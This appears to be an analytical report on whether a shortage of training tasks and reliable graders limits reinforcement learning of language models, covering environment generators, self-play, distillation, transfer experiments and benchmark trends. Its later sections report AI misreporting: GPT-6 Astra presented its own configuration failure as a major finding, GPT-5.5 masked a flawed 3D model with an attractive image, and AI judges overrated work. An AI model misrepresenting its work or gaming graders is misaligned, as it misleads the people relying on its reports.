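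Another of Zeng and colleagues' examples is finding a path that visits every point in a network exactly once. With 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders (20 × 19 × 18 and so on), but checking a proposed path requires looking at only its 19 connections. Calculus problems can work similarly, because differentiation follows fixed rules while reversing it often takes ingenuity. A program differentiates a function such as x² sin x to get 2x sin x + x² cos x, and the model has to find the original.

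These problems can be harder than anything their author could solve, which matters for frontier models because they have no stronger model to learn from. But a slight change to the question can make the answer hard to check. A program can easily confirm that a delivery route visits 20 towns and is under 500 kilometres long, but confirming that no shorter route exists may require searching for one. Likewise, a valid path through a network proves that one exists, but a model's claim that there is no path is much harder to check.

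Ordinary work often has no complete definition of a correct answer. Tests for the calendar bug can show that 29 February works, but not that other programmers will understand the new code. A second accountant may have to repeat most of the first one's work to check whether the first found every error in a ledger. Zeng and colleagues leave creative writing and long research reports to future work, partly because no algorithm can define the reward and there is no obvious way to control the difficulty.

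### Can a model write the generators?

Zeng and colleagues first tried having frontier models build the environments, but the results were poor without human help. Instructions could be ambiguous, generators could produce invalid or repetitive problems, and checkers could mishandle unexpected answers. The models also struggled to design problems that are much easier to check than to solve.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, avoided some of these difficulties by starting from programming-contest problems that already had correct solutions. They used GLM-4.6, a large open model, to turn 4,973 problems into 2,739 environments in four steps:

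1. The model identifies what controls a problem's size, such as the length of a list. The system keeps only problems with a single correct answer in a simple format.
2. The model writes a program that generates random inputs of a given size.
3. Several independent solutions run on those inputs and have to agree. The system also checks that inputs of the same size lead to sufficiently varied answers.
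4. The system finds the largest input that fits in a prompt and runs within the time limit, then divides the range into levels.

During training, the difficulty can fall as well as rise:

new level = old level + β × (pass rate − target pass rate)

β determines how quickly the level changes. Training uses 64 environments at a time. If the difficulty of one stops rising over ten steps, another takes its place, but the system may bring it back later, when the model may be able to learn more from it.

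Xu and colleagues compared these environments with two fixed sets of mathematics problems. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

| Starting model | Before RL | 7,500 MATH problems | DeepMath-103K | *SCALER* environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 25.7 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.9 | 52.0 | 51.1 | 54.3 |

Most of the improvement came from RL itself, and the generated environments added only 1 to 2 points over the better fixed set. But the larger model's score kept rising for more than 1,000 steps on the generated environments, while it levelled off earlier on the fixed sets. Neither model had been trained with RL before, so this is weaker evidence about running out of data than Zeng and colleagues' test on a saturated model.

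One of the generators that Xu and colleagues print shows how an environment can pass these checks and still teach the wrong skill. In the original contest problem, the solver gets a list of numbers and may reverse the signs of a run of numbers at the start and another at the end to make the total as large as possible. The printed generator produces only positive numbers, so reversing signs never helps and the answer is always the ordinary sum. Independent solutions would agree on that answer, and different lists would give different sums, so the environment would pass both checks even though it tests only addition. The printed code may be a simplified version of what ran in training.

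### Turning existing code into tasks

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model from Alibaba, combines two ways of turning code repositories into tasks.

One way to make tasks automatically is to collect recent changes from GitHub and reconstruct the software as it was before each change. Alibaba trained a separate model to build these environments and used automatic checks to remove tasks with broken graders. The other way is to plant new bugs in repositories that already run. For the calendar library, software could change the code so that February always has 28 days, confirm that a test now fails, and have a model write a user's complaint. Because the original code is a known solution and breaking code is usually easier than finding the fault, a system can create tasks that it couldn't solve itself.

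Planted bugs also make better use of working containers, which most of Ludwig and colleagues' bug-fix tasks lacked. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that SWE-smith, a 2025 system, shares one environment among thousands of tasks from the same repository. It also describes CLI-Gym, in which agents deliberately damage a working system so that another agent can learn to repair it. Scale-SWE divides the work among three agents, which build the environment, write the tests and write the problem description.

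When models write both the tests and the description, a misunderstanding can end up in both. A model that knows the planted bug may also describe it more precisely than a real user would. It might write that the function returns 28 days for February in leap years, when a user would report only that the app crashed. A model trained on thousands of bugs from one repository still learns mostly about that repository, much as training on Raoof and colleagues' artificial bugs helped little with command-line work.

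### Generating whole applications

*Agent World Model* (2026) extends this approach from existing code to new applications. Its pipeline started from 100 scenario names and produced 1,000 working environments and 10,000 tasks, with about 2,000 lines of code per environment. More than 85% of generation attempts worked the first time, and repairs took an average of 1.13 rounds.

Suppliers charge $20,000 for a copy of a website, so 1,000 environments would cost $20 million at that price. But the generated applications aren't copies of products that people use, and the success rate mainly shows that the code runs, not that the tasks resemble anyone's job or that the graders accept every good answer.

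The order in which a system creates the parts of a training task can affect their quality. *AutoGym* (2026) criticises earlier generators for writing a task before confirming that the environment contains a valid solution that a grader can check. Its pipeline first writes a blueprint that defines the valid solutions and how to recognise them. It then builds the environment, adds distractions, and derives the grader from the blueprint.

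For the accounting task, such a pipeline would first specify that someone had entered a $4,310 invoice twice. It would then generate a ledger, a bank statement and some harmless oddities, such as a late payment. The task would certainly have a solution, but the grader could still reject a sensible way of recording the correction if the blueprint didn't include it.

### Models that set their own problems

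In self-play, the model that solves the problems also writes them. Absolute Zero, a system Zhao and colleagues described in 2025, builds its problems from short computer programs. The model writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model then predicts the output, finds an input that would produce it, or reconstructs the program from examples.

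The model also earns a reward for proposing useful problems. If it solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is 1 − p, so a 25% pass rate gives a reward of 0.75. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the problem. This favours problems that the model can only just solve, which are also the ones that developers find hard to buy.

Self-play needs no human-written problems, but it depends on the interpreter to determine the right answer. Without an external check, the model could write a problem with a wrong answer, give the same wrong answer when solving it, and be rewarded for it. Xu and colleagues also warn that a model's ability limits how difficult the problems it generates can get. The interpreter relaxes that limit for programs because the model can write code whose output it can't predict, but a tax adviser's work has no equivalent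 of an interpreter.

The reward also does not favor problems that matter to people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that guide the choice of problems more closely. SwS looks for problems on which the model's accuracy stays low and gets worse, then generates new ones that target the same weakness. WebRL turns an agent's failed attempts on websites into new tasks. Both still need initial tasks from another source, so they are better at filling gaps around existing data than at finding a kind of work that nobody has included.

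### Can a model learn without verified answers?

When a developer has plenty of questions but few reliable answers, the simplest solution is a vote. The model answers each question several times, and the developer trains it as if the most common answer were correct.

Suppose the right answer is 52, and eight attempts give 48 five times, 52 twice and 50 once. The majority vote rewards 48. Under the GRPO formula, each attempt that answered 48 gets an advantage of about +0.77, and the others get −1.29, including the two that were right. Training therefore makes the model more confident in its mistake. Rewording the question can expose some of these errors, but not a misconception that affects both versions. Other methods directly reward the model for being confident in its answer, so they have the same weakness.

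Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DE-Venus*, tested such methods on Qwen3-8B-Base using difficult mathematics problems.

| Correct answers available | Method | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Standard RL | 46.7% | 69.0% |
| None | Majority vote | 42.7% | 67.0% |
| 10% | TraPO | 43.8% | 67.2% |
| 10% | GeoMin | 47.9% | 69.5% |

TraPO and GeoMin both use the labelled problems, whose answers are known, to decide which votes to trust. TraPO checks whether the pass rate on an unlabelled problem changes during training the way it does on labelled problems. GeoMin compares the model's internal activity during an attempt with its activity during attempts known to be right or wrong. GeoMin's advantage over standard RL is small and could be due to chance, but matching standard RL with a tenth of the answers would still greatly reduce the labelling needed.

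The same methods had more varied results in a business setting. Yang and colleagues trained a model to assign credit limits to loan applicants, using 500 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. On a scale where training on the labelled examples alone scores 100, adding the unlabelled data lowered the score to 97 when training used a simple vote or rewarded confidence. The score rose to 111 with TraPO and 114 with GeoMin, which both used the reliable labelled examples to decide which votes to ignore.

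These methods reduce the need for answers, but developers still need as many questions and environments. They also work worst on the hardest tasks. When a model solves a task only 2% of the time, which developers consider just high enough for RL, a majority vote will almost always reward a wrong answer.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer gets answers from a stronger model instead of creating them. The developer sends the stronger model requests, saves its answers or the full traces of its work, removes those that fail a check, and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. This is an efficient way to get demonstrations, but it doesn't provide graders unless the stronger model writes those too.

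Some synthetic data similarly depends on a more capable model. GLM-4.6 wrote the generators in *SCALER* and is far more capable than the 1.7-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models trained on them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a frontier model could write equally useful environments for itself. A frontier developer can distil its best model into cheaper ones, but it can't improve the best model this way.

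Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms is best treated as a rough upper limit on what those customers paid for distillation. The true figure could be far lower, because the violations also include reselling access without permission and using Claude in unsupported countries such as Russia, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*. These categories can overlap, since a developer distilling Claude might buy access from a reseller to hide its identity.

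Companies that rely on distillation also need continued access to the model they distill. Sostav reports that Anthropic tightened its checks on users in August and September 2026. A developer that loses access keeps the answers it has collected but can't get new ones when its training moves to harder tasks.

### Which parts stay scarce?

A $1 billion RL run might make five passes over 417,000 tasks, about 42 times as many as *Agent World Model* generated from 100 scenario names. Software could generate that many fairly easily, so the number of tasks is no longer the main difficulty. It is much less certain that the model would learn anything from the last 100,000 tasks that it had not learned from the first 10,000.

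A program could generate 400,000 ledgers, each with one invoice entered twice. Grading would be simple and reliable because the program can record which invoice it duplicated. But the model will soon learn to look for duplicates and ignore everything else. Adding more entries makes the task longer without requiring better accounting. The program could also plant missing payments, wrong exchange rates and forged receipts, but someone has to think of each kind of error and decide how to grade it. A real ledger may also contain errors that nobody on the project thought of, along with emails that partly explain them.

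Models can also suggest kinds of error, and may list more of them than any one accountant could, but the suggestions are hard to check. If a model gets wrong how a forged receipt should affect the accounts, the mistake may end up in thousands of graders, while a human author's mistake usually affects far fewer tasks. An expert can therefore do more good by reviewing one generator than by writing a single task, as long as the review catches the mistake.

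### Signs that production is becoming automated

Companies that sell training data use models heavily. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on inference, the computing needed to run models, as on employee salaries. The experts who write Mercor's tasks are mainly contractors, whose pay is a separate cost, so this ratio is not evidence that models have replaced most of the people.

At their usual share of Mercor's reported revenue, contractors would have received roughly $409 million in the first half of 2026, leaving $205 million. If Mercor had spent all of that on inference and salaries in a three-to-one ratio, inference would have cost about $154 million, and contractors would have received more than two and a half times as much. Mercor could have spent more by using investors' money, and the ratio may have changed by November, when Foody published it.

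Foody also doesn't say what the inference is for. Some of it may generate tasks or test them with trial rollouts. But Mercor uses an AI voice agent to interview candidates, and Foody says the spending pays for itself by making employees better at their jobs. Such spending would include ordinary help with programming and office work.

There is better evidence that models can take over the programming involved in building environments. Mint reports from Anthropic's filing that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. If environment suppliers can work in a similar way, copies of applications should get cheaper. Even so, Mercor bought Deeptune in 2026, apparently because it still valued the team's expertise and the hundreds of business applications they had spent two years recreating.

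If data companies started paying contractors a smaller share of their revenue, that would be a clearer sign of automation, particularly if customers kept buying the same kinds of tasks. It wouldn't be conclusive, because a company can also lower that share by cutting pay or selling the same tasks to more customers. The number of expert hours per accepted task would be a better measure, but data companies don't publish it.

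## Does a data shortage show in what models can do?

How many tasks developers need depends on transfer, which is improvement on kinds of work a model did not train on. Suppose a developer has 417,000 tasks, enough for a $1 billion RL run, and wants a model that can work in all 800 or so occupations Foody counts. If each occupation needs its own tasks, each gets about 520, but if training in 20 fields is enough to cover the rest, each of those fields gets about 21,000. In the second case, learning to fix the calendar bug would also help a model find a $4,310 error in a company's accounts, and developers could concentrate on fields where tasks are cheap to make and easy to grade.

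Researchers can measure transfer in small open models by training them in one field and testing them in others. Outsiders can't do this with frontier models, so they have to look for slower progress overall or for weak results in fields where data is scarce.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems only. They trained one copy by SFT to imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions, keeping only those with correct answers. They trained another by RL, using GRPO and a reward for each correct answer. They then tested both copies in mathematics and other fields.

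| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Coding | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Medicine | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Answering questions in a conversation | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

SFT and RL both raised the mathematics score by more than 20 points, but only RL improved the scores on every other test. SFT made the model worse at coding and much worse at following instructions. A developer that distils a large supply of mathematics solutions may therefore also need demonstrations from other fields to preserve the model's existing skills.

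The planning result probably overstates transfer. Both copies improved from 10.7% to between 65% and 69%, although they differed widely on most other tests. Perhaps the original model often failed to give its answer in the required format, and either kind of training fixed that. On the coding, science and medical tests, RL added an average of 9.5 points, a little over a third of its gain in mathematics.

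Planning also dominates the measure that Huan and colleagues use to summarise transfer:

transferability = 100 × (average relative gain in other fields / average relative gain in mathematics)

A relative gain is the improvement divided by the starting score, so a test with a very low starting score can outweigh all the others. The relative gain from RL was 511% in planning and 37% in coding. The published transferability of RL to other kinds of reasoning is 79.6, but it would be about 15 without the planning test.

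Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to how much each one changes the model. On mathematics problems, RL shifted the model's average internal activity less than half as far as SFT did. RL mainly changed how often the model used words that structure an argument, such as "but" and "so", while SFT also changed many words unrelated to the task. The explanation is less convincing for tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. SFT did the most damage on those tests, yet the two shifts in internal activity were almost equal (38.2 and 36.9).

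### Training in six fields

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested how RL in one field affects a model's performance in others. They assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 gradable tasks in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which mostly means predicting a program's output without running it. For each field, they used RL to train a separate copy of each of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 tasks from that field. They then tested every copy in all six fields.

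Scores in mathematics, coding and science rose substantially even when the model trained on other fields, while scores in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model trained on that field. The researchers hypothesize that the models had already learned a lot of mathematics, coding and science in pre-training, so RL in almost any field could bring those skills out. Difficulty may also be part of the explanation, because scores on the harder mathematics and coding tests rose much less when the model trained on other fields.

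A second measurement supports the idea that RL brings out some skills and teaches others. This is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. On AIME problems, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with its RL-trained version at 64 attempts, so RL had mainly made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives where from a list of clues, RL-trained models of both sizes solved puzzles that the original models did not. The models seem to have learned something new there, but they needed to train on puzzles of that kind to do so.

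Cheng, Hao and colleagues then trained both models on the whole collection and compared them with models that other teams had trained with RL from the same Qwen models. One of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), was trained mainly on mathematics.

| Test, 32-billion-parameter models | Guru (six fields) | ORZ (mainly mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 34.9 | 47.5 |
| HumanEval (short coding problems) | 90.9 | 84.3 |
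| Zebra puzzles | 45.2 | 0.5 |
| HiTab (tables) | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| FinQA (financial tables) | 46.1 | 45.2 |
| LiveBench (mixed questions) | 34.3 | 28.8 |

The larger Guru model, which had the broader training, averaged 54.2 over 17 tests, against 47.5 for the larger ORZ model. But the results for tables suggest that it learned particular kinds of question rather than a whole field. Guru's training tasks include questions from HiTab, and the Guru model leads on that test by almost 19 points. They include none from FinQA, a test on financial reports, where it leads by less than one point. The smaller Guru model did slightly worse on FinQA than the smaller ORZ model. The Guru and ORZ models differ in more than their training tasks, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with 3,000 tasks per field.

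The collection also had mixed effects on two wholly unfamiliar tests that the researchers had set aside, LiveBench and a test of following instructions. The larger Guru model scored highest on both, though it led a mathematics-focused model by only 0.2 points on following instructions. The smaller Guru model scored lower on both than a model trained mainly on science and mathematics.

Harder tasks may transfer less well than easier ones. In another experiment, the researchers trained the smaller model for 200 steps on either a full set of mathematics problems or the same set with most of the easy ones removed. The harder set raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on short coding problems from 82.3% to 73.1%. Developers have good reason to buy tasks that their model usually fails, but if this result holds for larger models, they also need to keep some easier tasks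 from other fields in the training data.

The 2026 experiments by Raoof and colleagues on agents and by Zeng and colleagues on generated puzzles fit the same pattern. Skills transferred in all these studies, but most strongly between similar tasks and when pre-training had already taught the skills. The studies used models far smaller than frontier models, and frontier models may transfer skills more widely.

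### Would enough variety produce general skill?

In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an undated essay from around 2025, machine-learning researcher Leandro von Werra sees "no notable signs of generalization" in language models. He thinks they do well on the tasks they train on and often fail on new ones, so uneven training data makes their abilities uneven.

His main example is programming. Early language models were good at recipes, gift ideas and advertisements, which are common on the web, but bad at code. They improved once developers made better use of public repositories, which record over a billion saved changes a year along with discussions of what went wrong. Models then got better at mathematics after developers searched the web for university exercises and added synthetic data. One Qwen model's mathematics data totaled as much as a trillion tokens. Models lag in science,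 he argues, because papers report results but leave out most of the failed experiments and discussions that produced them.

In June 2025, Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize agreed that RL generalised poorly, but they blamed a lack of variety in the training environments. Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a separate model for each language task. GPT-3 had trained on so much varied text that it could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples. Barnett and colleagues expected RL to produce the same ability once developers train models on thousands of varied environments, with tasks that would take people thousands of years in total.

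One weakness of the comparison with GPT-3 is that web text covers nearly every subject people write about, while the tasks Mechanize proposes, in which models rebuild existing programs, all involve software. These tasks would give a model practice in reading long specifications and recovering from its own mistakes, which is useful in any job, but no practice in deciding what a client needs. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge part of this, saying that a model trained this way might still be bad at high-level management.

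If von Werra is right, a model trained on a thousand new kinds of environment will improve at work that resembles them and stay weak elsewhere. If Mechanize is right, the model will also start to pick up unfamiliar work quickly once the environments are varied enough. A model that became good at a job without any similar training data would count against von Werra, while continued failure on unfamiliar work after training on thousands of varied environments would count against Mechanize.

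Either side could explain away a result that contradicted its view. Von Werra could say that the developer must have had similar data, and Mechanize could say that the environments weren't varied enough. Frontier developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can rarely check either explanation.

Anthropic's robotics claims show how hard it is to infer a model's training data from its performance. On RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says the model improved even on robotics tasks "on which it has never explicitly been trained", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. That improvement could be transfer from coding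 and vision. But Anthropic may have trained the model on other robotics tasks, and new robotics data would also explain why the score more than doubled from one version to the next.

The result of a small experiment by Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, is harder to explain by training on similar data. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes asking the model to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. The model read the code of the keyboard's two control apps to learn how its lights and joystick worked, then wrote six playable games on its first attempt. Because the model already knew how to read and write code, the result supports transfer to a new device within programming, but leaves open whether the skill extends to other fields.

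### Has overall progress slowed?

One might expect models to improve more slowly if developers were running short of useful data. The broadest measure of improvement, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Based on Epoch AI's estimates and the scores of successive leading models, it has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, with no visible slowdown up to September 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the leading scores that month as 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

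Later scores on the index are too close together to add much. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 at 166, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Fable 5.1 had gained two points in about five weeks, although it was the same model, presumably because Epoch AI had added or re-estimated results. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Fable 5.2 on the index by 19 November.

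Changes of this size would hide a recent slowdown. If progress had slowed from 15 points a year to 7.5 in mid-September, the leading score would have been only about 1.3 points below the old trend by mid-November, less than the change in Fable 5.1's score. The index also moved to a new statistical method on 4 November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so comparing scores across that date requires care.

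Even the steady rise up to September doesn't show that developers had all the data they wanted, because they were also using far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Training methods also improved, and developers bought more tasks.

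Suppose this growth in computing power and better methods would have added 20 points a year if good tasks had been unlimited. If a shortage took away five of those points each year, the index would still rise in a straight line, by 15 points a year. The line would bend only if the shortage got worse or another input stopped growing. The index is therefore good evidence against a sudden, severe shortage across all fields, but it can't rule out one that has been slowing progress for years.

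An average can also hide a data shortage in particular fields. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. If the ECI leans towards such tasks, it could keep rising as models improve at mathematics and coding, even if they don't improve at office work.

### Is office work falling behind?

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 ordinary tasks from its employees' jobs, including planning research, designing graphics and drafting short articles. Graders applied the standards that Epoch AI uses for its own staff. In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

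Employees would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. For example, in a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. Hong and colleagues found that the models were generally better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

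*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a November test of these two models and four others. None of this next generation met the standard for employees either, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the ECI.

These failures look striking beside the same companies' results in mathematics and coding, though the scores measure different things.

| Work | Test | Model | Result |
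|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% of problems solved |
| Software projects | FrontierSWE v2 | Fable 5.2 | 69.9% |
| Using a computer for office-type work | OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| Business workflows | AutomationBench | Fable 5.2 | 51.4% |
| Epoch AI's own work | 11 tasks, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 | 65% of criteria met |
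| Freelance projects | Remote Labor Index | Fable 5 | 15.8% as good as a professional's |
| Specialist professional and technical work | GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% |

The first figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the computer-use figure is also OpenAI's. FrontierMath counts solved problems, while Epoch AI gives credit for parts of a task, so the scores don't mean that GPT-6 Astra is two-thirds as good at office work as at mathematics. If Epoch AI had counted only acceptable work, the office-work score would have been zero.

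That zero would also be misleading, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and employees now partly automate that step. A test that keeps only unsolved tasks will always show models failing, however quickly they improve. The 11 tasks also come from one research organisation, whose work differs from an accounting firm's or a hospital's.

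Other tests of professional work show low scores but fast progress. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 paid freelance projects, worth $600 each on average, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. When the index was released, the best agent did only 2.5% of the projects as well as a professional. About eight months later, Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the gain came from better software around the models, including software that lets them operate graphical programs.

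OpenAI also reports gains in office work for GPT-6.2 Astra, including a 6.2-point improvement over GPT-6 Astra on an internal test of consulting, finance and design projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that the company trained the model to follow the templates professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. Von Werra describes this kind of gap, in which a model improves after a developer trains it on the missing work. The gains are also evidence that developers can find or make at least some of the data they need for office work.

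Models with the same overall score can have different strengths. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2, which had the same ECI score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, earlier in the autumn, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. Both companies have plenty of mathematics and software data, so their priorities and training methods can presumably make a model stronger in one field than another without any data shortage.

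Results on GDPx also don't fit a simple division between coding and everything else. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest overall score but did badly in software engineering, the field with the richest public data. The makers designed the benchmark to be difficult, and safety filters lowered some models' scores, so a low score may reflect the choice of tasks more than missing data.

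### A shortage of data or of reliable graders?

Coding and mathematics have more public records than office work, and much of the work is easy to grade with a test or a known answer. A model might be better at coding because it has seen more code, or because RL works better when the grader is reliable. Comparing coding with accounting can't separate these explanations, because accounting has fewer public records and is also harder to grade.

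Fields with either plentiful examples or easy grading, but not both, are more informative. Zebra puzzles are easy to grade but were probably rare in pre-training. A model trained mainly on mathematics scored almost zero on them, while one that had trained on generated puzzles scored 45. A reliable grader allowed researchers to make up for the missing data. Advertising copy is the opposite case, with abundant examples on the web but no clear test of quality. Von Werra says that even the first large language models wrote it well. That suggests plentiful examples can be enough for work of an ordinary standard, though a short advertisement is also much easier to produce than a set of company accounts.

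For freelance work, grading seems to be a large part of the problem. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI, the AI judges ranked the models in the right order but rated their work far too generously. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that they scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in the right software, which current agents do poorly.

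These errors would do serious harm in RL, because training would reward every bad project the judge accepted. If a judge accepts nearly three times as many projects as it should, almost two-thirds or more of those it accepts are bad. A developer could own records of thousands of freelance projects and still be unable to use them for RL without paying people to grade the attempts. Adding more records would not remove the need for human graders, though a more accurate judge might.

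Benchmark scores are also harder to interpret when the benchmark resembles the tasks used in training. Hong and colleagues warn that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark. High scores in mathematics and coding may therefore exaggerate how far ahead those fields are. The same could soon happen in office work, now that developers compete on tests of it. Kan and colleagues had 14 specialised data companies make the GDPx tasks. If some of those companies also sell training tasks, a developer could buy material that closely resembles the benchmark without seeing its questions. Such companies also benefit when a benchmark shows that models need more data in their field.

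Some data problems may not affect benchmark scores. Kan and colleagues call OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to work with and attribute this to very heavy RL combined with poor SFT data. They give no evidence about OpenAI's data, so this is only an informed guess. But GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on their own benchmark, so if they are right, a model can lead on difficult tasks and still communicate poorly because it lacked good demonstrations.

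### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree about whether data will limit progress, and few say when it would. Von Werra calls data the bottleneck and expects it to remain so unless researchers find a new way to train models. He thinks the remaining hard problems are those where data is sparse, private or impossible to verify. But he doesn't say when progress should slow, and he expects developers to keep fixing models' weaknesses wherever they can collect or generate data. His view is compatible with many more years of improvement in coding and much slower improvement in fields such as laboratory science.

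Barnett and colleagues think that the supply of environments in 2025 was far too small to produce general skill, but that existing software can provide enough tasks for the next stage. They doubt that this stage will be the last before AI can do all work. The first part of this forecast suits Mechanize's commercial interest, but the doubt about full automation does so less obviously.

Villalobos and colleagues likewise thought progress could continue after models had used all public human text. A forecast that one kind of data will run out therefore does not necessarily imply that models will stop improving.

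Other forecasters mostly extrapolate from the pace of progress. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task he gave it, but he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. In November, Mowshowitz wrote that superhuman AI researchers, or systems able to do all remote work, might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued and developers didn't deliberately slow down.

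Such extrapolation partly accounts for data, because the trend since 2024 already includes the effects of weak graders, narrow environments and developers' efforts to replace them. A forecaster can reasonably expect similar progress if those efforts keep succeeding at the same rate. But developers may have filled the easiest gaps first. They collected public code before they bought airline records, and they used RL on problems with known answers before they tried it on business projects. If each new field costs more to cover and improves models less in other fields, the past pace is a poor guide to how soon models will learn the remaining occupations. If skills transfer widely, however, progress would speed up in fields that nobody had trained models on, without new data.
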